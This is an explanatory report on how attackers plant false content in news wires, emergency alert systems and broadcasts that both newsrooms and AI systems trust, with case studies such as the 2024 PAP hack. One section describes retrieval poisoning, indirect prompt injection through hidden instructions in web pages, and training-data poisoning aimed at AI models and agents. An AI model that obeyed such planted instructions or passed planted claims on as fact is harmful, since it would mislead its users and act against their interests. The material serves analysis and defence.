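# How adversaries plant false content in sources that newsrooms and AI agents both trust

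## How newsrooms and AI systems come to rely on the same sources

A news agency reports events and sells its reports to other media. The best known include the Associated Press (AP) in the United States, Agence France-Presse (AFP) in France, and Reuters. Each sends a stream of dispatches, called a wire feed, to client newsrooms and other subscribers, and clients publish much of it as it arrives. The feed is a trusted channel, a source whose content people or machines use without checking it again. Broadcasters, Wikipedia, long-established newspapers and top search results can also be trusted channels. Newsrooms have relied on such channels for generations, and chatbots and other AI systems now rely on many of the same ones.

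Adversaries who get false content into a trusted channel benefit from that channel's reputation. States have tried this in influence operations, which are coordinated and usually concealed efforts to change what an audience believes or does. In 2024 the Polish Press Agency's feed carried a false report of a military mobilisation. Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, has affected chatbots' answers. Other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant false or hostile text themselves and record how an AI system responds.

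### From the wire to the reader

In an invented country with one national news agency, the transport minister tells a press conference that the Velm bridge has cracks and will close on Monday. The agency's reporter writes four paragraphs, a desk editor checks them against the recording, and the agency sends out the story. Thirty newspapers and radio stations use software that publishes agency copy automatically, so the story is on their websites within minutes, some under new headlines. Search engines index those pages. By evening, a volunteer has added the closure to the bridge's Wikipedia article, citing a newspaper page, and the next journalist who needs background starts from that article.

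People who pass on a news agency's report have decent reasons not to check it themselves. A newspaper has paid the agency to do the checking and may have no reporter near the event. Search engines rank pages by relevance and by signs of reputation, such as links from other sites, without confirming claims with the original source. Wikipedia's rules ask contributors for a reliable published source and discourage original research, so a volunteer who cites a newspaper has followed the rules. As a result, someone who counts outlets can mistake thirty copies of one dispatch for thirty independent confirmations.

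When a news agency quotes a public figure, such as a minister who says a bridge has cracks, it has confirmed that the minister said so, but not necessarily that the cracks exist. The agency's report includes the attribution ("the minister said"), but later headlines and summaries tend to drop it, so one official's claim circulates as fact.

News outlets routinely republish agency copy, even when the story is about the agency itself. Fortune's *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023) carries AP's own byline. *De nombreux médias s’allient pour former une coalition face à l’IA* (2026), on the Canadian news site Noovo Info, is AFP's account of a publishers' coalition that AFP had just joined. Both outlets labelled the copy as the agency's, but a reader who found the same story on the outlet's site and the agency's would still have only one source.

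### How a language model gets its information

A language model is a program that continues text, one fragment at a time. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well. Much of this training data comes from the open web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Training leaves statistical tendencies in the model but doesn't record their sources, so a model can state that a bridge stands in a certain town without a record of which page the claim came from. The training data also ends on the date when collection stopped, so a model with no other source has no information about the bridge closing on Monday.

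Developers get round this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents and the model answers from them. If a user asks whether the Velm bridge is open, for example, the software turns the question into one or more searches of the web or a closed collection, such as an agency's feed, and picks the passages that match best. It adds those passages and the question to the model's input, and the model writes an answer, usually with links.

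An attacker can exploit two details of this arrangement. The search selects pages for relevance, and a false page about the bridge can be as relevant as a true one. The model also receives the user's question and a stranger's web page as a single run of text. Developers mark where one ends and the other begins, and they train models to follow instructions only from the user, but this boundary is a learned convention that models sometimes fail to observe.

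An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search, read the results and choose what to look up next. A deep-research agent runs many searches on one question and writes a report with citations. Searching repeatedly can improve accuracy, since the agent may find a second source that contradicts the first. It also brings in far more pages, any of which someone may have planted, and a false page read early can influence every later search. Some agents can also send email or spend money, so a bad page can affect what they do as well as what they write.

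### The same feeds, under licence

Newsrooms and AI systems used to share sources because AI companies collected whatever newspapers had put online. Now they share them partly because AI companies sign contracts with publishers. Most of the entries below come from a running list of these deals kept by Press Gazette, a British trade publication. Some deals may have ended, so the last column gives the best available sign of whether each one still runs. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strikes deal with the Associated Press* (2026) gives a two-year term for the oldest deal. The newest deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the firmest dates. It runs through the 2028 general election, according to AP's own announcement, which is reproduced in Awesome Capital's blog post *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026).

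| Agency and AI company | Agreed or announced | What the agency supplies | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI | July 2023 | Part of its text archive, back to 1985, for training | May have lapsed in 2025, on the term that Shopifreaks gives |
| Reuters and Microsoft | October 2024 | News for Copilot Daily, a spoken summary | Terms confidential |
| Reuters and Meta | October 2024 | Real-time news for Meta's chatbot, at first only in the US | Terms confidential |
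| AP and Google | January 2025 | A real-time feed for the Gemini app | Google still named AP as a partner in December 2025 |
| AFP and Mistral | January 2025 | All its text stories, in six languages, for the assistant Le Chat | Multi-year deal; AFP still mentioned it in October 2026 |
| AP and OpenAI | May 2026 | US vote counts | In force through the 2028 general election |
| AP and Anthropic | November 2026 | Election-night data | Press report only; neither company has confirmed it |

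The French deal is the clearest example of the overlap. Le Chat answers questions about current events using the text news that AFP typically sends to paying clients in media, government and business, International Business Times reported. A false dispatch on that feed would therefore reach Le Chat as well as regional newspapers, unless Mistral filters what it receives. AP's vote count also goes to CNN, Fox News and the prediction market Kalshi, according to Shopifreaks, so broadcasters, chatbot users and people betting on the result may all be relying on the same numbers.

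Reuters does not publish its licensing terms, but the business appears to be growing. Trend's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026), a dispatch from the Austrian agency APA, reports that Reuters's revenue rose by 12 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 on higher licence income from news used to train AI. News agencies also have customers outside the AI industry. Digiday's *AP makes its archive AI-ready to tap the enterprise RAG boom* reports that AP spent nine to twelve months making tens of millions of texts, photographs and recordings machine-readable so that businesses' own RAG systems can use them.

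The evidence for the Anthropic deal is thinner. The trade magazine Adweek reported the deal on 4 November 2026, citing two unnamed people. By the day after publication, two accounts of the article disagreed about what AP had sold. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, wrote that the deal covered polling data and that Adweek had not mentioned election results. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), describes the chatbot Claude displaying AP's election results.

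Fabrice Fries, AFP's chief executive, said in the statement that Noovo Info carried that chatbots' answers often contain information which agency journalists first gathered and verified. He was arguing for payment at the time, and he gave no figure. The coalition he was joining wants to build the technical means to measure such use, which suggests that publishers do not yet have good numbers.

AI systems also take in plenty of material without a news licence. Press Gazette counted about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI since the end of 2023 and about six against the answer engine Perplexity, mostly from publishers who object to the copying. Some publishers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Blocking protects the publisher, but it may lower the overall quality of the pages crawlers can still collect, because propaganda sites have every reason to let them in.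 AI systems also draw on user-generated content, which is text that members of the public can add to a site, such as Reddit comments or Wikipedia edits. Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million or so a year for material to train its AI tools, and Press Gazette pointed out that Reddit posts probably contain copied news articles too.

### AI inside the newsroom

Newsrooms use language models to process material from their sources. OpenAI says the French daily Le Monde uses its technology to process news dispatches more efficiently and to enrich articles, so at least one large paper has a language model and editors working from the same dispatches. Press Gazette reported that a chatbot at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet answered more than 600,000 reader questions about the 2024 US presidential election. In May 2024 the World Association of News Publishers announced a programme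 with OpenAI to help 128 newsrooms across Europe, Asia Pacific, Latin America and South Asia adopt AI faster.

Newsrooms' checking has not always kept pace with their use of AI. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, describes AI as widely used in the trade and keeps a list of what has gone wrong. The New York Times, for instance, printed a quotation that the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre had never said. The words came from an AI-generated summary of his views. Nobody planted that error, but it passed from a model's output into a newspaper that other journalists, Wikipedia contributors and AI systems treat as reliable, and a planted falsehood could reach it the same way.

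### Ways in

An attacker can take over a channel by stealing an editor's password or breaking into the broadcast equipment. The false item immediately carries the channel's full authority, but seldom for long, because the owners notice and issue a correction.

Getting published under a false identity takes more patience. An adversary posing as a freelance reporter has to get each article past an editor, but may keep publishing for months if nobody checks the reporter's identity. Sites that accept user-generated content have almost no barrier to entry, because anyone can open an account and post, and moderators review the content afterwards, if at all.

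Flooding doesn't require access to a trusted outlet. The attacker publishes so much that a search, or a crawler collecting training data, is bound to pick up some of it. This should work best in a data void, a topic on which a search finds little reliable material, so that poor sources rank high. A flood of articles about a village council, for example, may have no competition, unlike one about the US president, whom thousands of newspapers cover.

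The remaining way is to imitate a trusted source by copying its look, name or address, without altering the source itself. A careful person may spot the odd web address, but a RAG system that passes on only the page's text may drop the clues that reveal the copy.

An attacker can plant a false claim or a hidden instruction. A false claim, such as "the Velm bridge is closed", succeeds when a person or an AI system accepts it as true. A hidden instruction is a command to the AI system, in text that a human visitor may never see, and it succeeds when the system follows it. Comparing sources is a good defence against false claims but does little against hidden instructions, because a command is neither true nor false. The defence against those is to keep the material the system reads firmly separate from the instructions it follows.

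Security researchers have separate names for the main types of attack. Retrieval poisoning means planting false content where a model's search will find it when the model answers a question. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content a model will read, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. Training-data poisoning means planting content that developers will later collect as training text, and its effects may appear long after the original page is gone.

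### Entry, pickup, acceptance, effect

The Velm bridge example can also show what an attack has to achieve, if the bridge is now assumed to be sound. At 6:10 one morning, an attacker logs in to the national agency with a stolen password and sends out a dispatch announcing that the bridge is closed. The attacker has achieved entry, which means the false content is in the channel.

The next stage is pickup, when other sites and systems start using the content. Thirty client websites publish the news dispatch automatically, search engines index the pages, and a chatbot's search returns three of them when a haulage firm's dispatcher asks about the morning's routes.

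A downstream system accepts content when it treats the content as true or, if the content is an instruction, follows it. The chatbot accepts the report when it tells the dispatcher that the bridge is closed, citing three newspapers that all ran the same four paragraphs. A local radio station also picked up the news dispatch but did not accept it, because the morning editor called the bridge authority first and dropped the story.

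The fourth stage, effect, is a changed decision or belief. The haulage firm sends twelve lorries round by the motorway, and they arrive two hours late. If the dispatcher had looked at a traffic camera, the attack would have got through the first three stages and failed at this one.

The following chapters examine nine cases, including both real operations and experiments, to establish how far the content got through these four stages and how good the evidence is for each. The stages require different kinds of proof. A server log can establish entry. A search for copies can establish pickup, but it will return fact-checkers' debunkings as well as credulous repeats. To establish acceptance, someone has to read what the newsroom or chatbot did with the content. Experimenters can measure acceptance closely, but they often plant the content themselves, so their results may reveal little about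 how hard entry would be for an outsider. Effect is usually the hardest to show. If twelve lorries arrive late, for example, the cause looks like ordinary traffic unless someone asks the dispatcher why he chose that route.

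## The false mobilisation report at the Polish Press Agency, 2024

The Polish Press Agency (PAP) is Poland's state-owned news agency. Its journalists publish more than 1,000 dispatches a day in its main product for newsrooms, the Codzienny Serwis Informacyjny (Daily News Service), according to a PAP brochure (2024). On Friday 31 May 2024, nine days before Poland voted in the European Parliament election, intruders published a false dispatch under the agency's name. PAP removed it within minutes, but the intruders published it again.

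### The afternoon of 31 May

The report appeared at 2 p.m., marked urgent, and gave the prime minister, Donald Tusk, as its source. It announced a partial mobilisation from 1 July, in which Poland would call up 200,000 former soldiers and civilians and send them to Ukraine. TVP Info's *Fałszywa depesza Polskiej Agencji Prasowej* (2024) adds that the text listed particular occupations, which made the threat more vivid. The subject was also topical because the foreign minister had said that week that the government should not rule out sending troops (Notes from Poland, *Fake Polish Press Agency reports on sending troops to Ukraine blamed on Russian hackers*, 2024).

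PAP withdrew the report after eight minutes, according to an AP dispatch published in The Independent as *Poland says a fake news report on mobilizing 200,000 men was likely …* (2024). At about 2.15 p.m. Tusk's chief of staff, Jan Grabiec, wrote on X that the report was untrue. It went out again at 2.20 p.m., so the intruders still had access twelve minutes after PAP first withdrew it. PAP quickly withdrew the second copy too. Its deputy editor-in-chief, Justyna Wojteczek, then told the broadcaster Polsat News that the agency had found and secured the route the intruders used.

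Tusk and his digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, blamed Russia that afternoon. Gawkowski also thanked Polish journalists for quickly recognising the report as disinformation. This was easier because the text was, as AP put it, unprofessional-looking. Bloomberg Law's *Poland Suspects Russia Behind False PAP Story on Mobilization* (2024) was online by 3.26 p.m. Warsaw time, so the foreign press was covering the false report as a suspected attack less than an hour and a half after it appeared.

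Jarosław Kaczyński, leader of the main opposition party, Law and Justice, blamed the incident on Tusk's takeover of the state media the previous December. After the takeover, the government had put PAP into liquidation, a legal procedure that left a liquidator in charge of the agency while it kept operating. The dispute over who had weakened PAP is easier to document than any panic about conscription.

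### Website or wire

Where the report appeared determines who received it, but accounts differ on the location. Notes from Poland and the European Alliance of News Agencies, in a statement that PAP republished, say it was on PAP's website. AP's reporter wrote that the intruders pushed it "to the wire". TVP World, the English-language channel of Polish state television, refers to the agency's news feed, and Heise's *Ukraine war* refers to its ticker. Polskie Radio's *Cyberattack on Poland's national Press Agency PAP* (2024) says the report appeared on the website "and in its service".

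Some of the confusion probably comes from the Polish word *serwis*, which can mean a wire feed or a website. PAP's brochure uses it both for the Daily News Service, which clients buy, and for public sites such as its health portal. In a statement that Friday, published in English by PAP (2024), the agency's two top managers wrote that the reports had gone out "on the PAP service", which could mean either.

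Other parts of the statement suggest that the false report went out on the wire. The managers thanked PAP's subscribers for a response that had helped to stop the disinformation quickly, and subscribers were best placed to help if they had received the dispatch. The managers did not tell clients that the feed was unaffected. The Czech agency ČTK had given that assurance after a break-in the month before, and PAP had a strong commercial reason to do the same if it could. The report probably reached clients' feeds as well as the website, although PAP's managers never explicitly confirmed this.

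There is therefore good evidence that the false dispatch entered the trusted channel, but much less that the agency's clients picked it up, since none of these accounts identifies a client that published it as true. The story did spread on social media, and BECID (2024), a Baltic centre that studies disinformation, fact-checked a post about it. The Polish government's incident-response team later judged that the attack had limited effects.

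### How the intruders got in, and who they were

Gawkowski gave the fullest account of the break-in the next day, in an interview with PAP (2024). He said the attackers had prepared over a long period, used malware against one employee to capture passwords, and later used that access to publish the false report. This account was provisional, as the following Monday he told the newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza that investigators still had to work out how anyone had got into PAP's internal systems.

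The later official record differs slightly. In its annual report, *Raport o stanie bezpieczeństwa cyberprzestrzeni RP* (2025), CSIRT GOV, the incident-response team of Poland's Internal Security Agency, puts the PAP attack under a standard label for exploiting an internet-facing application. The report doesn't mention malware on an employee's computer. The two accounts may still be compatible, because CSIRT GOV also applies the label to a campaign in which attackers guessed and reused passwords to enter remote-access services. If PAP's publishing system accepted logins from the open internet, a stolen password would fit both accounts.

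The public case for Russian responsibility rests mainly on motive and timing. Experts told TVP Info that the dispatch matched an established Russian claim that the West is dragging Poland into the war. One of them, Michał Marek of the Jagiellonian University, made his analysis conditional on Russia or Belarus being responsible. TVP World reported a few days later that the first evidence confirmed Russian hackers were behind the attack, but in the remarks it quoted, Gawkowski confirmed only that the attack was planned.

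CSIRT GOV was more cautious than the ministers. It wrote that the attack "may" fit the pattern of state-sponsored information operations and did not name a country or group behind it. The same report has separate entries for several groups, including the Russian espionage group APT28 and UNC1151, which specialises in disinformation, but lists the PAP attack under other sponsored activity. Russia's embassy in Warsaw told Reuters it had no knowledge of the attack and declined to comment further, according to The Record's *Poland to probe Russia-linked cyberattack on state news agency* (2024).

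PAP reported that Warsaw prosecutors had opened an investigation into disinformation by people acting for foreign intelligence and had given it to the Internal Security Agency. The offence carries at least eight years in prison, according to PAP. A Russian operation remains the most plausible explanation, but the Polish authorities have not published technical evidence that would let outsiders check it.

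### Break-ins at ČTK and Ukrainska Pravda

The ČTK attack in April 2024 shows that the route a false story takes affects who receives it. The story appeared on the agency's website in Czech and English. It claimed that the security service had foiled a Ukrainian plot to kill Slovakia's president-elect, Peter Pellegrini, and named a Ukrainian diplomat in Prague as one of the plotters. Readers noticed that the attacker had misspelt Pellegrini's name. The Record's *Hackers publish fake story about Ukrainians attempting to assassinate Slovak president* reported ČTK's statement that the attacker had posted the story directly to the site, so it never went to clients.

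Newsrooms that relied on ČTK's feed were therefore safe unless someone also looked at the website. Similarly, a chatbot that used only the licensed feed would not have seen the false story, but one that searched the open web could have found it at the agency's real address, which would have given no reason for suspicion.

ČTK declined to release further details, and no public evidence tied the attack to a particular group. The Record said the attack resembled the work of Ghostwriter, also known as UNC1151, which the security company Mandiant has linked to the Belarusian government. Ghostwriter once used a hacked Polish site to publish a false story about a migrant murdering a priest. Benjamin Read of Mandiant recalled that people disproved it by phoning the priest, who was alive.

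Hackers have attacked Ukrainska Pravda, one of Ukraine's largest online newspapers, at least twice. In February 2024, hackers posted the same false report on its website and those of three other outlets, claiming that Russia had destroyed a Ukrainian special-forces unit in the city of Avdiivka. One of the other outlets, the business site Liga.net, removed the story, but its software had already shared it automatically on the outlet's X account, according to The Record's *Several Ukrainian media outlets attacked by Russian hackers*. The hackers also took over Ukrainska Pravda's X account and posted there.

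On 7 May 2026, intruders used the passwords of several Ukrainska Pravda columnists. The International Press Institute, a press-freedom organisation, reports in *Ukrainska Pravda hacked by Russian sources* (2026) that they posted the same text on each account, claiming that Ukraine's main enemy was "nationalists" or "Nazis" rather than Russia. The columnists included Darya Kaleniuk, who runs an anti-corruption organisation, and the writer Oksana Zabuzhko. Ukrainska Pravda's deputy chief editor blamed Russian actors because of what the text said, which is suggestive but weak evidence, since anyone can imitate Russian propaganda.

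In Zabuzhko's case the intruders replaced a post from 2008. Few people reread an eighteen-year-old blog post, so the replacement could go unnoticed for longer than a new column would. Anyone who found it might also assume that she had written it in 2008. A regular reader who saw the same words under several names would suspect a break-in at once, but a retrieval system that fetched only one of the pages would lack that clue.

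### The false AP tweet of 2013

The PAP dispatch was in Polish and needed a person to read it, but hackers had earlier posted a false report where trading software might also have been reading. On Tuesday 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, they used AP's verified Twitter account to announce two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. Other users shared the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), which uses the episode to motivate a mathematical model of how opinions move prices.

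The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1 per cent, in two minutes, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. Oil fell, and gold and the dollar rose. KQED reported a Reuters estimate that the drop briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, a broader index. AP and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes. Most indexes finished the day higher, so the losses were mostly on paper, but anyone who sold near the bottom lost real money to the buyers.

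A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility for the hack, but nobody had corroborated the claim when the Press Herald published its account of the crash. Later accounts, including the survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), describe the hack as attributed to the group. It remained unclear whether the hackers meant to move the market, as people who plant false financial news for profit do.

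The extent of computers' role in the fall is also unsettled. By 2013 trading firms could buy news that programs could scan for words such as "explosion" and act on without a person reading it. Joe Saluzzi, of the brokerage Themis Trading, told National Public Radio that the speed of the fall almost certainly pointed to high-speed programs (Jim Zarroli, *Fake tweet causes financial markets drop*). A security investigator quoted by KQED also blamed automated trading. Less than a year before, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a crash set off by a hacked news site and automated retweets (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*).

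But speed alone doesn't prove that a program read the tweet. Many trading programs respond to falling prices and don't read news, so a few quick human sellers could have set them off. A news-feed supplier quoted in the story Dawn carried said his service left out Twitter because it contained too much noise and too little context. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* says only that automated trading "probably" contributed, and also gives weight to investors' trust in AP. Settling the question would require records linking particular orders to programs that had read the tweet.

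The 2022 survey shows that within 60 seconds several Twitter users were asking whether someone had hacked the account. The market still kept falling for about another minute. A trader doesn't have to believe a report to sell on it. In a fast market, even a one-in-ten chance that the president is hurt can make it seem prudent to sell first and check afterwards.

Eight minutes is fast for an editor who has to notice a false report, confirm that no colleague wrote it and take it down, but the 2013 fall and most of the recovery took less time.

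### What happens after an agency withdraws a dispatch

An agency can't delete copies of a story from its clients' computers, so it withdraws the story by sending another message on the same feed that identifies the bad item and tells clients to stop using it. English-speaking agencies call this a kill, and PAP calls it an annulment. Many feeds also carry a machine-readable identifier and status for each item, so a client's software can remove a cancelled story without waiting for an editor. This works if the client has set up its software to act on the status and the story still carries its identifier. Once a journalist has pasted two paragraphs into her own article, somebody has to read the notice and recognise that the article uses the withdrawn story.

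The agency has even less control over copies in search engines, archives and screenshots. A search engine keeps its copy of a page until it revisits the page or the site's owner asks for removal. Digital archives may keep theirs indefinitely, often with good reason, because historians and investigators need to know what appeared. Agnieszka Legucka of the Polish Institute of International Affairs, discussing cloned news sites with TVP Info, noted that fake stories can keep circulating as screenshots, which a withdrawal notice doesn't remove.

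These problems affect AI products in different ways. A chatbot that receives a licensed feed can drop a cancelled item immediately, but only if its developer has built it to process cancellations. A chatbot that searches the web depends on how recently its search index was updated, and deleting a page does not change a model already trained on it. The PAP dispatch was probably online too briefly for many crawlers to collect the original, but they had much longer to collect any copies.

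They also had plenty of time to collect the debunkings, which can contain the false claim too. Notes from Poland quoted the dispatch's first three sentences in a paragraph that doesn't itself call them false, though the surrounding paragraphs do. A person who reads the whole article won't be misled, but a retrieval system that splits articles into passages could return the quotation without the warning. Good systems retrieve more of the surrounding text, and a capable model may well recognise the story, so this failure is possible but nobody has shown it here.

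There is no documented case of an AI product repeating a hacked dispatch from PAP, ČTK or any other news agency. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the agreements that supply live agency news to chatbots date from after May 2024, so few were in place during the PAP attack. Chatbot conversations are also private, so a wrong answer given at 2.05 p.m. and corrected by 2.30 p.m. might leave no public trace. The clearest documented case of software passing on a hacked story is Liga.net's automatic post to X.

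### What signed news would have stopped

Engineers have proposed digital signatures as a defence against this kind of attack. A publisher signs each item with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the key's holder signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. *Posting with credibility in Micro-blogging systems using Digital Signatures and Watermarks* (2016) proposed this for tweets, using the AP hack as an example. It treats a false post from a hijacked account separately from a fabricated picture of a post that never existed. The best-known scheme today comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose standard attaches signed records of origin to media files, mainly photographs, video and audio.

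The protection from signing would have depended on who could use PAP's key. If the publishing system signed whatever a logged-in employee sent, the intruders' dispatch would have carried a valid signature, which clients' software would have treated as further evidence that it was genuine. An agency could require a second editor to approve each dispatch with a key on a separate device. A stolen password would not have been enough then, although malware might still have tricked the editor into approving the wrong text. The second approval would delay every urgent story, and agencies compete on speed.

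Signatures would have been more useful against the ČTK and AP attacks, where the intruders bypassed the newsroom's normal system. ČTK's website could have refused any story that lacked the newsroom's signature. A trading program could have ignored an unsigned tweet from AP, but only if AP had signed all its genuine ones. As long as most real news is unsigned, readers can infer very little from a missing signature. A signature with a reliable date would also have exposed the change to Zabuzhko's 2008 post, because the new text would not have matched the old signature.

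If an agency signs a dispatch and later withdraws it, the signature on every copy remains valid, because the agency did send it. Software that receives a copy would therefore have to check with the agency whether the dispatch has been withdrawn, and keep checking for as long as it uses the text.

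## Hijacked broadcasts and false emergency alerts

An editor who received PAP's false dispatch could phone the prime minister's office before publishing it. In the United States' Emergency Alert System (EAS), the decision to broadcast is often automated. Radio stations, television stations and cable companies use the EAS to interrupt their programmes with warnings of tornadoes, floods and other dangers. Their equipment can pick up a warning from another station and rebroadcast it before any of their own staff have heard it.

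### How an alert passes between stations

An alert sent over the air opens with header codes, which are data encoded as sound and give the type of emergency, the area affected and the time the alert expires. A two-tone attention signal follows for 8 to 25 seconds, then a spoken message, then more codes that mark the end. The equipment reacts to the codes rather than to the attention signal and speech that listeners respond to.

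Suppose a county office warns that a dam may burst, and a large local station broadcasts the alert. Receivers at smaller stations nearby monitor the large station all day. Each receiver decodes the alert's header and compares its six-digit location codes with a list programmed by the station's staff. If the county is on the list, the receiver interrupts the programme and broadcasts the whole alert, including its codes, on its own station's signal. Receivers at other stations pick up that signal and do the same. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, calls this relay a "daisy chain" in *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order on the system's security.

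The Emergency Action Notification is the code that announces a message from the president, and modern equipment automatically gives it priority over all other codes and programmes.

Stations also collect alerts over the internet from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which digitally signs each one. The FCC has kept the older relay as a second path, partly because it can still work when a disaster knocks out the internet and mobile networks.

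### The zombie alerts of 2013

On 11 February 2013, the Montana television station KRTV broadcast an emergency alert saying that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living. The same warning interrupted the children's programme Barney in Michigan, according to WYSO's *'Zombie Alert' Also Aired In Michigan; Hacking Traced To Overseas Source* (2013). An early AP report, *Hacked alert systems warn of zombies* (Karoub and Brown, 2013), listed four states where people had heard it. A law firm's client alert, *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013), reported that it had affected ten television stations in five states.

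The intruders had reached the alert equipment itself. Broadcasters blamed poor password security, according to a Reuters report summarised by Security Magazine (2013), and security experts added that stations had left the equipment open to the public internet. The FCC responded with an urgent advisory, reproduced in CommLawBlog's *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Secure EAS Equipment* (2013), that told stations to replace the factory-set passwords and put the equipment behind firewalls.

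The equipment could not judge whether the spoken message was plausible. Viewers could easily dismiss a warning about zombies, but a more believable lie would have been harder to spot. The FCC's 2026 order also mentions false alerts of a "radiological hazard" that intruders sent to cable subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, again through internet-connected EAS equipment.

### A radio show sets off a presidential alert

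The widest documented relay of a false alert was an accident. On the morning of 24 October 2014, the country-music presenter Bobby Bones was discussing a cable company in Washington, DC, whose monthly EAS test had interrupted a critical moment of a World Series game. His programme played a recording of an alert from the first nationwide EAS test, on 9 November 2011, and the recording included the genuine code for a presidential message.

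The show went out on 82 stations. Some receivers monitoring those stations had a "strict time" setting, which rejects an alert whose date doesn't match the current one. Receivers without it treated the code as the start of a presidential message and rebroadcast it. More receivers picked it up, and false alerts spread across several states, according to the FCC's *iHeartCommunications, Inc* (2015), a settlement with the show's owner. iHeart had itself reported the incident to the FCC. It admitted breaking the rules, paid a $1 million penalty and agreed to use the strict setting on all its own EAS equipment by August 2015.

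Strict time checking would not stop every replay. The header gives the day and hour but not the year, so the same clip played at the right time on 9 November 2014 could have passed as current.

This accident gives better evidence of the pickup and acceptance stages than the zombie attack does. The FCC established that machines at other stations received the code from a broadcast and acted on it. The settlement does not measure the effect on the public, although the FCC warned that misusing the tones teaches people to ignore them.

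### Hijacked studio links

In 2025 attackers concentrated on the studio-transmitter link, the equipment that carries a station's programme from the studio to a remote transmitter. Many of the links they hijacked used devices made by Barix. DysruptionHub's *A string of radio hijacks exposes a deeper broadcast weakness* (2026) describes several cases. In September KPOG, a low-power station in Des Moines, aired obscene lyrics and a false Emergency Alert System message after someone got into its Barix device and changed the password. Attackers hijacked KRLL, in Missouri, twice in one week.

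Two of the attacks in November came through backup equipment. On the 19th, a Radio IQ frequency near Richmond, Virginia, went silent, which triggered a switch to a backup feed that hijackers had taken over. Four days later, racist messages replaced KFNC Houston's live commentary on an American football game. The station was relying on a Barix backup after a power cut the day before had damaged its transmission equipment, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025).

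The FCC then issued a public notice that cited the Houston and Richmond attacks, according to *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025). The FCC's 2026 order dates the notice to 23 November, the day of the Houston attack, but this appears to be an error. Satter and Vicens (2025), in *FCC says hackers hijack US radio gear to send fake alerts, obscenities*, reported for Reuters that the FCC issued it on Wednesday, 26 November.

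Barix said some customers had put its devices on the open internet with weak passwords or none. The FCC also attributed the problem mainly to stations' security habits, not to defective equipment. Matt Krick, a broadcast engineer, told DysruptionHub that a new audio server he had put online received about 90 login attempts on its first day, before he had told anyone its address.

A false alert sent over a hijacked link could in principle spread beyond one station. If other stations monitored the hijacked one, and the intruders' audio contained valid header codes for the right area, the other stations' receivers could relay the alert. An imitation of the attention signal alone would alarm people but not trigger the receivers. DysruptionHub raises this wider relay as a possibility but reports no case of a hijacked link causing it.

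### Attacks and new rules in 2026

The FCC wrote in June 2026 that successful attacks had continued into that year, but did not name the stations. DysruptionHub describes one likely case. According to a Facebook post, listeners to 107.7 The Bay, in Michigan, heard sped-up Disney music, fake alert sounds and then silence at about 6 p.m. on 5 April. Its writer confirmed that the station existed, but not how long the incident lasted or how anyone had got in.

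A mistake in October was better documented. Langan (2026), in *Station Logs Catch Alaska EAS Test*, reported, based on station logs, that stations elsewhere in the country had received an EAS test intended only for Alaska.

New security rules took effect on 29 September 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). Stations must use passwords of at least 15 characters or an equally secure login method, install security updates promptly and protect the controls with a firewall or a separate network. The FCC had recommended similar steps for years without enough success. REC Networks, which represents small broadcasters, had told the FCC that anyone on the internet could reach the login screen of a common EAS device on 730 servers. In the 2023 nationwide test, about 23 per cent of EAS units had outdated software or no longer received regular updates.

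The FCC considers these rules insufficient to stop a foreign state from sending false alerts. Stations must reject an internet alert with an invalid signature, but they may broadcast one with no signature. The FCC has proposed closing that gap.

Signing the alerts that stations relay over the air would be harder. The header travels as sound, which carries data slowly. An advisory group calculated that a signature of a common type, sent twice for reliability, would add 8.6 seconds. Each station in the chain might have to check the alert and sign it again, so five relays could add more than 40 seconds to a tornado warning. Receivers would also need the internet to fetch up-to-date certificates, but the relay is supposed to work without it. A signature covering only the header would also not protect the speech that follows.

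### Takeovers aimed at viewers

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers took over the news ticker on the television channel Ukraine 24. During a live broadcast, they displayed a message, supposedly from President Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. A fake video of Zelensky calling for surrender spread on social media the same day, and intruders posted it on a Ukrainian news website.

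Ukraine 24 confirmed the hack, and Zelensky rejected the message in a video that day. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the fake video, which was crude: the head fit badly on the body and the voice was unusually deep. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a fake surrender video, so some viewers had already heard the warning. Ukrainian forces kept fighting, but that doesn't show how many viewers believed the message, even briefly.

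In December 2023, a bulletin about the war in Gaza interrupted streaming television programmes in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada. The presenter appeared to be AI-generated. In February 2024, Microsoft attributed the operation to a group it calls Cotton Sandstorm, which it links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was the first Iranian influence operation Microsoft had detected in which AI played a key part in the message. Microsoft's account did not include the number of viewers or any measure of whether their opinions changed.

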